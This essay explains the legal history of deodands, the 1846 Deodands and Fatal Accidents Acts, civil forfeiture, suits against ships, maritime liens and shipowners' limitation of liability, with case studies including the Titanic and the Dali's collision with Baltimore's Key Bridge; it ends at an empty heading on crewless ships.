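The religious explanation starts from the word "deodand", which means "to be given to God". Campbell said that the proceeds of deodands had originally paid for masses to speed the dead person's soul out of purgatory, since the person had died unprepared. He thought it strange that a Protestant country still had such a law. Other writers see the deodand as a ritual that helped a community recover from a sudden death by casting out a symbolic culprit. But English juries did not put the object on trial, and the historian MacCormack doubts that they thought of it as evil.

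A second possible reason is money. Deodands were part of the Crown's ordinary revenue, and the Lord Chancellor worried in 1845 that abolishing them would mean compensating the lords and corporations that had acquired the right to collect them. One member put the Crown's income from them at only £700 or £800 a year, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* report for 11 August 1846. Revenue gave the Crown a reason to keep the practice, but it does not explain why jurors valued ladders at sixpence, unless they were protecting their neighbours from the Crown.

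In a 2005 study on which Kirton-Darling relies, Anna Pervukhin argues that juries decided case by case, considering matters such as negligence, and that legal writers then tried to extract rules from their inconsistent decisions. For example, lawyers held that there was no deodand when a child under 14 died in an accident with something that was not moving. Pervukhin thinks the Tudor jurist Staunford created this rule unintentionally when he generalised from old jury findings. Most such children had probably died at home, and jurors had not wanted to punish grieving parents.

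Another historian, Sutton, suggests a fourth possibility, that the deodand began as compensation for the family and only later became a forfeiture. MacCormack thinks the evidence on its origins is too thin for a firm conclusion. The evidence on later practice is better, and it favours Pervukhin. A wish to adjust the penalty would explain why a jury picked out a rope and spared the ship, but a belief in guilty objects would not. By the nineteenth century, some juries openly said they were adjusting the penalty. The Spectator reported that one jury charged £10 on a steam-carriage that had fatally injured a man in London "to show that the Jury disapproved" of such vehicles on common roads.

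### Sonning and the railway deodands

Railways brought far more deaths before juries, and railway owners were richer than earlier ones. A legal magazine of the time reported that deodands rose quickly in 1840, to £500, £800 and finally £2,000. Companies sent lawyers and often a director to inquests. After an accident on the Eastern Counties line that year, The Spectator quoted a juror who had heard that the company did not intend to pay a shilling.

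The best-known case began before dawn on 24 December 1841, when a Great Western Railway goods train from London to Bristol ran into earth that had slipped onto the line in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The company had put its third-class passengers between the engine and the heavily loaded goods waggons. When the engine left the rails and slowed, the waggons behind crushed the passenger carriages, and nine people died.

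Despite the coroner's reluctance, the jury attached "great blame" to the company for the position of the carriages and imposed a deodand of £1,000. Another account puts the total at £1,100. *The Times* reported that friends of the nine dead would get £100 each, and some of these friends wrote to Mr Palmer, the local lord of the manor, to ask for the money. Palmer replied through the newspaper that the deodand might not belong to him and that it was too soon to say how it would be distributed.

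A government inspector cleared the company of blame, and the Court of Queen's Bench then quashed the deodand on technical grounds. Sutton found no payment to Palmer in the company's accounts, but did find that the company had paid hospital bills for the injured. The £1,000 deodand led to newspaper reports and petitions, but the families apparently received no money from it.

The Queen's Bench quashed nearly every large deodand that came before it in these years. One reason, Campbell told the Lords, was that deodands applied only to accidental deaths. If the owner or his servant had been negligent enough for the death to be manslaughter, the jury should have returned a verdict against that person instead. But juries imposed large deodands when they thought somebody was to blame, and none otherwise. So the more clearly a jury explained why the company deserved to pay, the easier it was for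 the company's lawyers to overturn the finding.

Thomas Wakley, a radical member of Parliament and the coroner for Middlesex, tried to avoid the problem by careful drafting. After an accident on the London and Birmingham Railway, his jury imposed a deodand of £2,000 on the company, which had kept on a man with a record of serious misconduct. Wakley told the Commons, as Hansard records, that he had the document checked by his solicitors, the Attorney General and a leading barrister. The barrister kept it for two days and said "it would hold water", but the Queen's Bench declared it worthless.

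This was probably the case The Spectator reported in December 1840. The jury in that case imposed a deodand of £2,000 on an engine and tenders, and also found a dead man named Joseph Simpson guilty of wilful murder. If so, the verdict included the kind of finding that, according to Campbell, ruled out a deodand.

### The two Acts of 1846

The common law already allowed people injured by a railway company's negligence to sue it. But a victim's right to sue ended when he died, and his family had no claim for his death. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords in May 1846 that a company would be very sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg, but would not care a farthing if it killed him.

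In 1845 Campbell introduced a bill to abolish deodands, and Lord Lyttelton introduced one to give families a claim. Neither became law that year. Campbell said he would not abolish deodands without the new claim, because railway directors and coach owners needed some reason to be careful. Lord Denman, the chief justice whose court had quashed so many deodands, agreed. He thought deodands were the only existing safeguard against reckless killing, so abolishing them was a strong reason to pass the other bill.

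Campbell brought both bills back in 1846. According to Hansard, he had heard that one railway company could muster eighty votes in the Commons against the compensation bill. Members instead raised problems with its drafting. Some asked whether a claim against the party who "caused" the death would reach only a careless workman and not his employer. James Stuart-Wortley warned that such a workman was usually "a man of straw", with no money to pay, and argued that deodands at least gave the poor cheap and quick compensation. The Attorney General replied that a deodand depended on the value of the instrument, not on the size of the loss. The Commons rejected Wortley's call for further inquiry by 51 votes to 6.

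The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August and took effect on 1 September. Its preamble, in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, calls the old law "unreasonable and inconvenient". The Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, received assent on 26 August.

| | Deodand | Claim under the Fatal Accidents Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A jury finds that a thing caused a death, and in law need not find fault | Someone causes a death by a wrong for which the victim could have sued if he had lived |
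| Who pays | The owner of the thing | The person or company legally responsible |
| Measure | The value of the thing | The family's financial loss |
| Who receives the money | The Crown, or a lord or corporation with a grant from it | The victim's close family |

### Did a claim on the company replace a charge on the train?

Politically, it is about right to say that families' new claim for damages replaced the deodand. Campbell and Denman treated the claim as the substitute for whatever deterrence deodands had provided, and Parliament passed the bills as a pair. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords that awards to families would teach careless railway companies "a proper lesson".

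It is misleading as an account of the companies' legal liability. Railway companies already owed damages to people they negligently injured. In December 1842 the Queen's Bench heard a claim by Dr Carpue, who had been badly injured in an accident on the Brighton line the year before. A local newspaper, reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020), reported an "important verdict against the company". The Act of 1846 extended this liability to deaths. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that the bill should not shift liability from one party to another, and the Lord Advocate, Scotland's senior law officer, said that it created no new ground of liability.

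Before 1846, a victim's family had no claim against the owner, so the deodand neither replaced nor added to one. It worked more like a fine whose size depended on the equipment involved. An 1851 article in The Spectator put the price of an engine at £1,200 or more and that of a carriage at about £300. On those figures, a jury that took an engine and three carriages at their true value could charge about £2,100, however many people the train had killed. The claims that families gained in 1846 had no such ceiling. The Attorney General had pointed out that the family of a man with an income of £10,000 a year would recover far more than an artisan's family.

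Some families nevertheless lost by the change. A jury could impose a deodand within days, at an inquest in a local public house, and could use the threat of one to bargain. The new claim required a lawsuit and proof of both negligence and financial loss. Kirton-Darling reports that many families never got to court, and that workers' families did especially badly because the courts held that an employee had accepted the risks of the job. For these families, the right to sue was worth little more than the chance of a share in a deodand. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that "all interests are arrayed against the survivors", however gross the neglect.

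It is also unclear how much either charge deterred. According to the same *Spectator* article, every crash already cost a company hundreds or thousands of pounds in wrecked equipment, yet companies still let accidents recur because they cared more about saving on wages and other regular costs. If the writer was right, a penalty of similar size would have changed little.

### American forfeiture and the innocent owner

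American governments can still take property because of what somebody did with it. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself (an action in rem), such as a car, boat or sum of money that it links to a crime, and it often doesn't have to convict the owner of anything. Lawyers frequently describe civil forfeiture as a descendant of the deodand.

The best-known statement of that account is the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). A company had leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico, and the authorities seized it after finding marijuana on board. The company knew nothing about the drugs, but the Court upheld the forfeiture. The Court began its history of the practice with the deodand.

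The same opinion acknowledged that deodands never became part of the American common law, which weakens the claim that modern forfeiture descends from them. The constitutions of New Hampshire and Vermont even forbid them. The colonies did adopt English customs and shipping statutes, under which the government could seize ships and cargoes for breaches of trade law. These statutes are a more convincing ancestor of modern forfeiture because they too dealt with illegal use, whereas a deodand required a death and needed no crime. Deodand and modern forfeiture are alike in that the state receives the property and the owner's innocence may be no defence.

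The Court did suggest that an owner might have a constitutional objection if someone had stolen the property, or if he had done everything he reasonably could to prevent its illegal use. The yacht company had not shown that it took such steps.

*Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) showed how little this protected innocent owners. Detroit police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a car he and his wife, Tina, owned jointly and had recently bought for $600. A Michigan court ordered the car forfeited as a public nuisance and gave Tina Bennis nothing for her half, although she had not known what he was doing. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require Michigan to protect her share. The state also convicted her husband, so the forfeiture did not replace his own liability.

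In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence to most federal civil forfeitures, but not to those under state laws such as Michigan's. An owner can keep the property by proving that he did not know of the illegal use, or that he did what he reasonably could to stop it once he found out. It also mattered under Roman law whether a master had known of the wrong and could have stopped it, but a master who had not known still had to pay or give up the slave.

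## How can a ship be sued?

In civil forfeiture the government sues a piece of property and keeps it. A private creditor can bring the same kind of suit, called an action in rem, against a ship. An officer of the court detains the ship in port, and if nobody pays or gives security, the court can sell it and pay the creditors from the proceeds. The English judge Sir George Jessel said in 1881 that a claimant could get judgment against a ship "without a single person being named" (quoted in Corcione 2013, *Bring the vessel to court*).

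### The claim that follows the ship

The strongest claims create a maritime lien, a claim on the ship itself that remains attached when the ship changes owners. Collision victims, unpaid crew and salvors (people who rescue a ship in danger) all have maritime liens. American law grants liens to suppliers more readily than English law does. In a case about a canal-boat's wharfage (the fee for using a wharf), the American judge Benedict held that every lawful contract the master made for the ship's benefit implied a lien.

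A maritime lien does not depend on possession, unlike a garage's lien on a repaired car, which normally ends when the garage gives the car back. According to *The Sea Corporation* (Anderson, 2023), a maritime lien arises at once, without any entry in a register, and binds even an honest buyer who had no notice of it. Lawyers sometimes call it a "secret lien".

Other claims allow an arrest only if the claimant can connect the ship to a person who is liable. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tisand (Pty) Ltd v The Owners of the Ship MV "Cape Moreton"* (2005) shows how much weaker these claims are. The claimants said a cargo of zircon sand was damaged on a voyage from South Africa to China, at a loss of about US$224,000. They blamed Freya, the company that then owned the ship. In May 2004 Freya sold the ship to another company, Alico, for US$7.225 million. The claimants started their action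 ten days after the date on the bill of sale, and a marshal arrested the ship on 8 June.

A claim for about 3 per cent of the ship's price was enough to stop it. The court ordered its release three days later, because a P&I club (a mutual insurer for shipowners) had promised security in a letter. But the promise applied only if the law had authorised the arrest, and the court held that Freya no longer owned the ship, even though the Liberian register still listed Freya as the owner. The claimants therefore lost their security and had to seek payment from Freya itself.

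If the ship's crew had instead negligently sunk another vessel on that voyage, the victim's lien would have survived the sale. Alico would have had to pay or lose the ship it had just bought. It could then have sued Freya, which had promised in the bill of sale that the ship was free of liens.

### Release or sale

An owner whose ship is under arrest can come to court and provide a bond or an insurer's letter. The ship can then sail, and the security replaces it as the source of payment for the claim. Under English law since *The Dictator* (1892), the court can also give judgment personally against an owner who appears, for everything he owes, even if that is more than the ship or the security is worth. Suppose a ship worth £1 million causes £1.5 million of damage, and no cap on liability applies. The court can take only the ship if the owner stays away, but he can owe the full £1.5 million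 if he appears and loses.

If nobody provides security, the court can sell the ship. Mortgage lenders and others with an interest in the ship can join the case to protect it. As Corcione explains, every claim that could have been brought against the ship then applies to the proceeds of the sale instead. The buyer gets a clean title, free of the old liens. Without that rule, bidders would offer less in case a secret lien turned up later, leaving less money for the creditors.

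The court then pays the claims in order of rank, which varies between countries. Crew wages have long ranked near the top, and an 1827 treatise put them before all other charges. Collision victims generally rank above suppliers and other contract creditors. Among similar claims, the traditional rule puts the latest first, the reverse of the usual rule for mortgages. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the reason in 1824: "The vessel must get on." A supplier who gets a stranded ship moving again also helps the earlier creditors, since a working ship is worth more to them.

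Under this rule, a lender who knows that later creditors may collect before him will charge more or refuse to lend. Anderson notes that the U.S. Congress saw this as a defect and created a mortgage with better protection in the Ship Mortgage Act of 1920.

### Why a ship suited this

A merchant ship was worth a lot of money and needed credit far from home, because its master could not carry enough coin to pay for food and repairs in every port. A supplier in Lisbon could not easily investigate a group of shipowners in Boston, but he could see their ship in the harbour. If he could recover the debt from the ship, he could extend credit without knowing anything about its owners.

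Arrest also solved a problem of jurisdiction, because a court that could not reach the owner could still reach the ship before it left port. A ship is hard to hide and has to enter a port to earn money. It can also be in only one port at a time, whereas an AI agent can run on several servers at once.

The English admiralty court, which dealt with maritime cases, had a further reason to rely on arrest. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the common-law courts stopped it from hearing most suits against persons. That left it mainly with actions in rem, and it could usually award no more than the value of what it had seized.

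### Is the ship the wrongdoer?

American judges explained these suits by treating the ship as a person that could make contracts and do wrong. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this idea even though the ship's owners were innocent. The captain of an armed brig had stopped and fired on other ships during a trading voyage. The Court upheld the forfeiture of the brig because maritime law could treat the vessel as the offender, whatever its owners had done, but it did not forfeit their cargo.

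That was a penalty payable to the government. In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a private victim's claim. In July 1863 the British steamship China left New York for Liverpool and sank the American brig Kentucky just outside Sandy Hook. Everyone agreed that the China's pilot, a local expert who guides ships in and out of port, was at fault. New York law required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, and the first to offer his services had a right to the job. The China's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a man the state had forced on them.

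English courts would have accepted that argument. They reasoned that employers are liable for servants because they choose them and can give them orders, but a shipowner could do neither with a compulsory pilot. If the owner was not liable, the ship was not liable either. Some English statutes expressly exempted owners, but the courts also exempted them under the Liverpool and Newcastle pilotage acts, which had no such clause. On English principles, the Kentucky's owners could have claimed only against the pilot.

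The American court rejected the defence, holding that liability under maritime law did not depend on the rules about masters and servants. The collision had created a lien on the China, so the Kentucky's owners could recover from the ship. In *Homer Ramsdell* (1901), the Court confirmed that a shipowner was not personally liable for a compulsory pilot's negligence. The American victim could therefore recover up to the value of the ship, but not from the owner personally.

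The Court also gave practical reasons that do not depend on treating a ship as a person. A pilot would often be too poor to pay for a sunken ship. He worked for the ship's benefit and was paid by its owner. The owner had chosen to send the ship to a port with this rule, while the Kentucky's owners had done nothing wrong. Parliament reached much the same result in the Pilotage Act 1913, which made the owner answerable for a compulsory pilot.

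### Or is arrest a way to reach the owner?

For a time, English law came close to the American view. In *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), the Privy Council, which heard admiralty appeals, held that a suit against a ship differed in nature from one against its owner. After *The Dictator*, English judges increasingly explained arrest as a way to make the owner come to court. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, went further in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998.

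The Indian Grace was carrying munitions from Sweden to India in 1987 when a fire broke out in the hold. The crew put it out, and 51 shells worth about £9,000 were thrown away. The Indian government sued the shipowner in India over the missing shells and won. It also began an action in rem in England, claiming that heat had damaged the rest of the cargo. *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, describes the English claim as covering the entire cargo.

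A 1982 English statute barred a claimant who had won abroad from suing the same party again on the same cause of action. India argued that it had first sued a company and was now suing a ship. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords did not. Lord Steyn called the idea of a ship as defendant "always a fiction", which had once helped the admiralty court defend its powers but was no longer needed. The owners became parties to the action as soon as the claimant served the writ, whether or not they came to court, so the statute barred the second claim.

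India would have had a better argument under the American theory, because the company and the ship would have been different defendants. But the facts did not fit that theory well, because India had arrested the Indian Endurance, a sister ship that had not carried the munitions. It is hard to call that ship the wrongdoer, but arresting it makes sense if the aim is to reach its owner. Corcione nonetheless counts the arrest of sister ships against the English theory.

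The English theory works less well when a ship has been sold. If arrest is only a way to make a liable owner appear, it is unclear why a collision victim can still arrest a ship that now belongs to an innocent buyer. Lord Atkin raised this puzzle in 1922. Lord Steyn avoided it by setting maritime liens aside, which Corcione thinks undermines Lord Steyn's reasoning. The lien is better understood as a right over property, like a mortgage, which can bind a buyer who owes nothing personally, without treating the ship or the buyer as guilty.

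### Did it begin as revenge?

Holmes argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that noxal surrender, deodands and suits against ships began as forms of revenge. He thought people later forgot this reason but kept the rules, and judges found new justifications for them.

Holmes's main example was a leased ship whose master had been chosen by the lessee. If the master negligently ran it into another ship, the owner was not personally liable, but the victim could have the ship sold. Holmes contrasted this with a hired horse and waggon, which the victim of a careless driver could not seize from the stable that owned them. A foreign owner's ship might be the only security within reach, and Holmes thought this practical argument had helped to keep the rule alive but had not created it. He believed people found it easy to blame a ship because it was "the most living of inanimate things".

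The *China* opinion gives him some support. It describes a medieval rule that made the ship primarily liable and let the owner escape liability by abandoning it to the creditors. A Roman master could likewise escape liability by surrendering the slave.

The dates give Holmes's account less support. According to the legal historian Holdsworth, whom Anderson cites, liens for collision damage were not well established in England until the middle of the nineteenth century. *The Bold Buccleugh* was decided five years after Parliament abolished deodands. Holdsworth traced liens for contract debts to a Roman form of pledge that left the property with the debtor. Revenge is a poor explanation for those liens in any case, because a debt for something like a new sail doesn't involve any injury by the ship. Two later scholars, Gilmore and Black, regarded all Anglo-American maritime lien law as a nineteenth-century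 creation.

These suits are also unlikely to have developed from deodands. The money from a deodand went to the Crown rather than the victim, and ships were exempt at sea, where admiralty law mattered most. Anderson prefers the practical explanation that creditors went after the ship because it was there and the owner was not. Holmes was right that the two devices are similar, but the evidence that they share an origin is weak.

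### A company inside a hull

Anderson is more interested in what the lien did for business. He argues that ships had most of the features of a modern company before companies were widely available. In England, investors commonly divided a ship into 64 shares, which they could sell without asking one another. The investors who held most of the shares by value decided how to use the ship, and the master ran it at sea.

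The lien set the ship's assets apart from its owners' other property. If one of the owners went bankrupt on land, his personal creditors could not take the value of the ship ahead of the crew, collision victims and suppliers who held liens on it. The same protection covered the freight, the money the ship earned by carrying cargo. Roman slave-run businesses had lacked this half of asset partitioning, which protects a business's assets from its owner's personal creditors.

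Priority could keep the business together only because the rules of co-ownership generally prevented individual investors from forcing a sale. American courts would order a sale when the owners were evenly split over how to use the ship, but a minority could not demand one.

Anderson thinks company law and maritime law developed similar answers to similar problems. He found no evidence that the designers of company law copied maritime law. But a company's assets are set apart for all its creditors, while a lien protects only those whose claims the law recognises as maritime.

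The ranking of liens improves on company law in one respect, because it puts crew and collision victims ahead of mortgage lenders. When a company with limited liability fails, a bank with a mortgage over its assets normally gets paid before involuntary creditors such as accident victims.

Suppose a ship sells for $5 million after costs, and its creditors are owed $7.7 million. The middle column below follows the usual American order, in which a protected mortgage is paid before a later fuel bill. The last column shows a simplified company insolvency in which the bank has a mortgage over the only asset and unpaid wages are paid next.

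| Creditor | Owed | Paid under maritime ranking | Paid in an ordinary insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | $0.2m | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Collision victim | $3.0m | $3.0m | $0.69m |
| Bank with a mortgage | $4.0m | $1.8m | $4.0m |
| Fuel supplier | $0.5m | Nothing | $0.11m |

The collision victim recovers everything instead of less than a quarter, mostly at the bank's expense. A bank that expects this has a reason to ask about the ship's safety and insurance before it lends. But even with priority, the victim recovers everything only if the ship sells for enough. If it had sold for $1 million, the victim would have received only $800,000, and a ship that sinks in the collision may leave almost nothing to sell.

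### Was the owner still liable?

Arresting a ship did not in itself release its owner from liability. Under a rule the U.S. Supreme Court adopted in 1844, an unpaid supplier could sue the ship, or instead sue the master or owner personally. Collision victims could also have claims against both the ship and its owner, depending on who was at fault.

| Situation | Claim against the ship | Claim against the owner personally |
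|---|---|---|
| The owner's crew negligently causes a collision | Yes | Yes |
| The crew of a charterer (someone who hires the ship) causes it | Yes, in American law | No, but the charterer is liable |
| A compulsory pilot alone causes it, in American law | Yes | No |
| A compulsory pilot alone causes it, in English law before the 1913 Act took effect | No | No |
| The owner's crew causes it, and the owner then sells the ship | Yes, even against the buyer's wishes | Yes against the seller, no against the buyer |

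When the owner's crew is at fault, the ship's liability is additional to the owner's. The victim keeps the personal claim against the owner and gains security and priority from the claim against the ship. When a charterer's crew or a compulsory pilot is at fault, American law lets the victim claim against the ship even though the owner is not personally liable. For medieval owners who could abandon the ship to end their personal liability, the ship's liability was a substitute for their own, but this resulted from the right to abandon the ship, not from its arrest. Modern owners can often cap what they owe under separate rules on limitation of liability.

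The personal claim may still be worth little. Anderson notes that many shipping groups now put each ship in its own company. The victim of a collision can sue that company for the full loss, but may find nothing to collect beyond the ship and its insurance.

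## How far could a shipowner cap what victims recovered?

A shipowner whose crew negligently causes a collision owes the victims full damages, even if they exceed the ship's value, but for centuries maritime law has let owners ask a court to cap the total. This right is called limitation of liability. The United States still sets the general cap at the value of the ship. Noxal surrender similarly let a Roman master who had not known of the wrong hand over the slave and owe nothing more.

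Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851. Patel (2025), in *The Infamous “Titanic” Law and the Key Bridge Collapse*, quotes a House report predicting that the law would "increase the number of American ships". An investor on land would no longer risk losing everything he owned because of the conduct of a crew he could not watch.

### How the American cap works

The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Exoneration and Limitation of Liability* (2022), caps the owner's liability at the value of the ship plus its "pending freight", meaning what it earns from the voyage. Courts value the ship after the accident, so the cap falls as damage to the ship increases. The Supreme Court held in 1886, in a case about the steamer City of Norwich, that the owner doesn't have to add his insurance money to that amount. An owner can therefore collect the full value of a lost ship from his insurer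 while his victims share only the value of the wreck and any pending freight.

The shipowner usually starts the case himself. According to the UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, he can get an order requiring everyone with a claim from the voyage to bring it in that action.

| What the court finds | What the owner owes |
|---|---|
| No fault for which the owner is answerable | Nothing |
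| Fault, but without the owner's "privity or knowledge" | The proven claims, up to the cap |
| Fault in which the owner shared, or of which he knew | The proven claims in full |

If the fund is too small, claimants share it in proportion to their losses. The cap does not apply to crew wages. In 2022 Congress also removed it for small passenger vessels, such as those carrying up to 49 passengers on an overnight domestic voyage.

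### When the ship is lost

When the Titanic sank in 1912, its owner, the White Star Line, was left with little of the ship besides some lifeboats. Claims came to $16 million, but the American fund to pay them is usually put at about $92,000. Most of that was fares and freight charges. The lifeboats, which people often say made up the fund, were worth only about $5,000.

In 1914 the Supreme Court held that the Act could apply to the disaster. Patel reports that White Star then settled for $664,000, or about four cents per dollar claimed. Patel counts this as a case in which the owner proved that it lacked privity or knowledge, but the parties settled before any final trial of that question. White Star paid about seven times the fund, which suggests that it was not sure of keeping the cap.

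The tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef off Cornwall in March 1967 and spilled its crude oil onto British and French coasts. Its owner asked an American court to cap its liability at $50, the value of the one lifeboat that survived. Britain got around this by arresting a sister ship, the Lake Palourde, in Singapore. The British and French governments eventually accepted £3 million between them.

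### A separate minimum for deaths and injuries

In 1935 Congress responded to the problem of tiny funds by adding a minimum for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships. Since 1984 the minimum has been $420 times the ship's tonnage. If the victims' share of the general fund is less than that, the owner must make up the difference, which goes only to people with claims for death or injury. The minimum does not apply to tankers, tugs, fishing vessels, barges or pleasure yachts.

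### What the owner knew

To limit his liability, the owner has to prove that the cause of the accident was outside his privity or knowledge. Courts have generally required him to show that he hired a competent crew and fixed any defects that reasonable diligence would have revealed, so he cannot keep the cap by never inspecting the ship.

A shipowner can keep the cap without taking every possible precaution. Patel describes a case about the Gulf Shore, a fishing vessel that hit an oil platform while a faulty refrigeration system distracted its crew. The owner, Omega Protein, could have given the crew better procedures for avoiding collisions, but the courts blamed the crew's navigational error and let the company keep its cap.

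The test is stricter on shipowners when the claims are for deaths or injuries. The law treats the owner as knowing whatever the ship's captain, or the owner's superintendent or managing agent, knew by the start of the voyage. Suppose a captain sails with a radar he knows is broken, and the ship sinks another vessel. The families of the dead can use the captain's knowledge to lift the cap, but the owner of the other vessel's cargo has to rely on what the company's managers knew or should have found out.

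### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

The container ship Dali lost power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six construction workers died. Six days later the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to clear them of liability or, failing that, to cap it. Their *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) shows how they calculated the cap.

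| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the ship before the accident | $90,000,000 |
| Less estimated repairs | $28,000,000 |
| Less estimated salvage costs | $19,500,000 |
| Plus pending freight (36 days' hire at $32,500 a day) | $1,170,000 |
| Proposed fund | $43,670,000 |

An insurer promised the court that sum, with interest. The same papers show that Grace Ocean had insured the ship itself for $90 million. If the Dali had sunk beyond recovery, the company could have claimed up to that much for its own loss, while the general fund would have held little or nothing.

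The $43.67 million figure leaves out the minimum for deaths and injuries, which would be about $40 million for a ship of 95,128 tons. Suppose claims for deaths and injuries came to $100 million and all other claims to $3.9 billion. The general fund would pay about 1.1 cents on the dollar, or $1.1 million for deaths and injuries and $42.6 million for everything else. To reach the minimum, the companies would then have to add about $38.9 million for deaths and injuries, bringing their total to roughly $82.5 million. Families and injured workers would recover about 40 per cent of their losses, while the state of Maryland would recover about 1 per cent of what it lost when its bridge was destroyed.

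The court planned to hold a trial on the cap first, without a jury, starting on 1 June 2026. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, one open issue was whether Synergy controlled the ship closely enough to count as an "owner", since the Act protects owners and those charterers who crew, supply and navigate a ship themselves. Another issue was what the companies had known. Federal investigators traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire. If nobody in management could reasonably have found the loose wire, the cap might have held, at least against the property claims. But the ship had also lost power in the days before the accident, and in May 2026 prosecutors charged Synergy with knowingly relying on an improper fuel pump and then lying about it. Synergy denies the charges.

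The trial never took place. Associated Press' *Judge postpones civil trial over deadly collapse of Baltimore’s Key Bridge* (2026) reports that late settlements resolved all the remaining death claims, and Judge James Bredar postponed the case indefinitely. On 25 August he dismissed most of the other claims for reasons unrelated to the cap.

| Claimant | Result |
|---|---|
| U.S. government, for clean-up costs | Settled for $102 million |
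| State of Maryland | Settled for $2.25 billion |
| Families of the six workers | Settled for undisclosed sums |
| Dockworkers, businesses and their insurers, for lost income and added costs | Mostly dismissed |
| City of Baltimore | May pursue damage to a water main, but not its other losses |
| Baltimore County | May pursue damage to waterways and shoreline |
| Owners of damaged cargo | Four claims may proceed |

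The federal figure comes from Simpson's *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2026). The dismissed claims failed under *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars people from recovering purely financial losses when the damaged property belonged to someone else. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* gives the example of a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth. Abolishing the cap would not have helped that company, because the Dali's owner owed it nothing.

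The two disclosed settlements come to more than fifty times the proposed fund, so the companies and their insurers must have thought they had a serious chance of losing the cap. Even so, Maryland will have to find much of the money for a new bridge elsewhere, since ABA Journal puts the cost of rebuilding at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) explains that the state considered the companies' resources and insurance limits before it accepted. In practice, those probably mattered more than the 1851 Act.

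Maryland also plans to sue the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which did not own the ship and so has no obvious claim to the Act's protection. According to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026), the state keeps the first $50 million it recovers and splits the rest equally with the Dali companies until the companies have received $2.25 billion. If Hyundai paid $1.05 billion, for example, Maryland would keep $550 million and the companies would get $500 million back.

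### Caps based on tonnage

Many other countries follow a 1976 convention, amended in 1996, which the United States has not joined. The convention bases the cap on the ship's tonnage, so the fund is the same size whether the ship is wrecked or undamaged. It also protects more people, including charterers, managers, operators, salvors and anyone for whose acts the owner or salvor is responsible.

Victims get a larger fund in return for a cap that Carey (2024), in *Pushing the Limits*, calls "almost unbreakable". To break the cap, they have to prove that the person claiming it personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. An owner who negligently failed to find a loose wire would keep the cap.

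Under the convention limits in force since 2015, the total cap for a ship of the Dali's size would be about $175 million, about twice the American figure in the example above. Two-thirds of that would be set aside for deaths and injuries, leaving only about $58 million for property claimants to share, and Maryland would have had little chance of breaking the cap. Maryland probably did better under the older American law, because it could credibly threaten to break the cap.

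### Insurance that victims can claim directly

A cap does not guarantee that victims will be paid if the owner has no money. Liability insurance may not help either, because shipowners' mutual insurers traditionally require the owner to pay the victim first and then claim the money back, which a bankrupt owner cannot do.

After the Torrey Canyon spill, governments agreed on a different system for oil spilled from tankers. Under the present version, from 1992, the owner is liable without proof of fault, with a few exceptions such as war. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or similar security up to its liability cap, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the owner broke the terms of the policy, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct. A separate fund, paid for by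 companies that receive oil, covers some losses above the cap.

The oil convention generally bars pollution claims against the crew, pilot, charterer and manager, so victims must claim from the owner, the insurer and the fund. They lose several possible defendants and part of any very large claim, but in return they get a payment that doesn't depend on proving fault or on the owner's solvency. The American Act of 1851 doesn't offer victims this exchange, because it caps liability without requiring the owner to insure.

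### Is a cap worth keeping?

Hardly anybody defends these caps as fair to victims. The English judge Lord Denning said "limitation of liability is not a matter of justice" and called it a rule of public policy. Sir Barry Sheen, another English judge, objected that limitation stops courts from ordering full compensation for losses the law otherwise recognises.

Carey defends caps mainly by arguing that without them, owners might be unable to get insurance and would risk ruin on every voyage, or premiums would rise and consumers would pay more for goods sent by sea. The argument has some force, since an insurer needs to know the most it could have to pay, but that maximum does not have to be the value of a wreck. The Dali had far more cover available than its proposed fund, even though the industry knew that American courts could break the cap.

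The argument that a cap encourages investment has weakened since 1851. Most businesses then were partnerships, and corporations were active in only a handful of industries, as Anderson notes. Investors can now own a ship through a company, which would usually limit their liability even without the Act. Basing the cap on the ship's value also favours owners of old, cheap ships, which can do as much damage as new ones.

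The best argument for a cap is that victims may prefer a smaller sum that is certain to be available over a full claim against a company with no assets. This supports a cap only when the law also requires somebody to provide the money, as the oil convention does. Even a sum that is certain to be available can be far too small, as the $50 in the Torrey Canyon case was.

### Ships without crews

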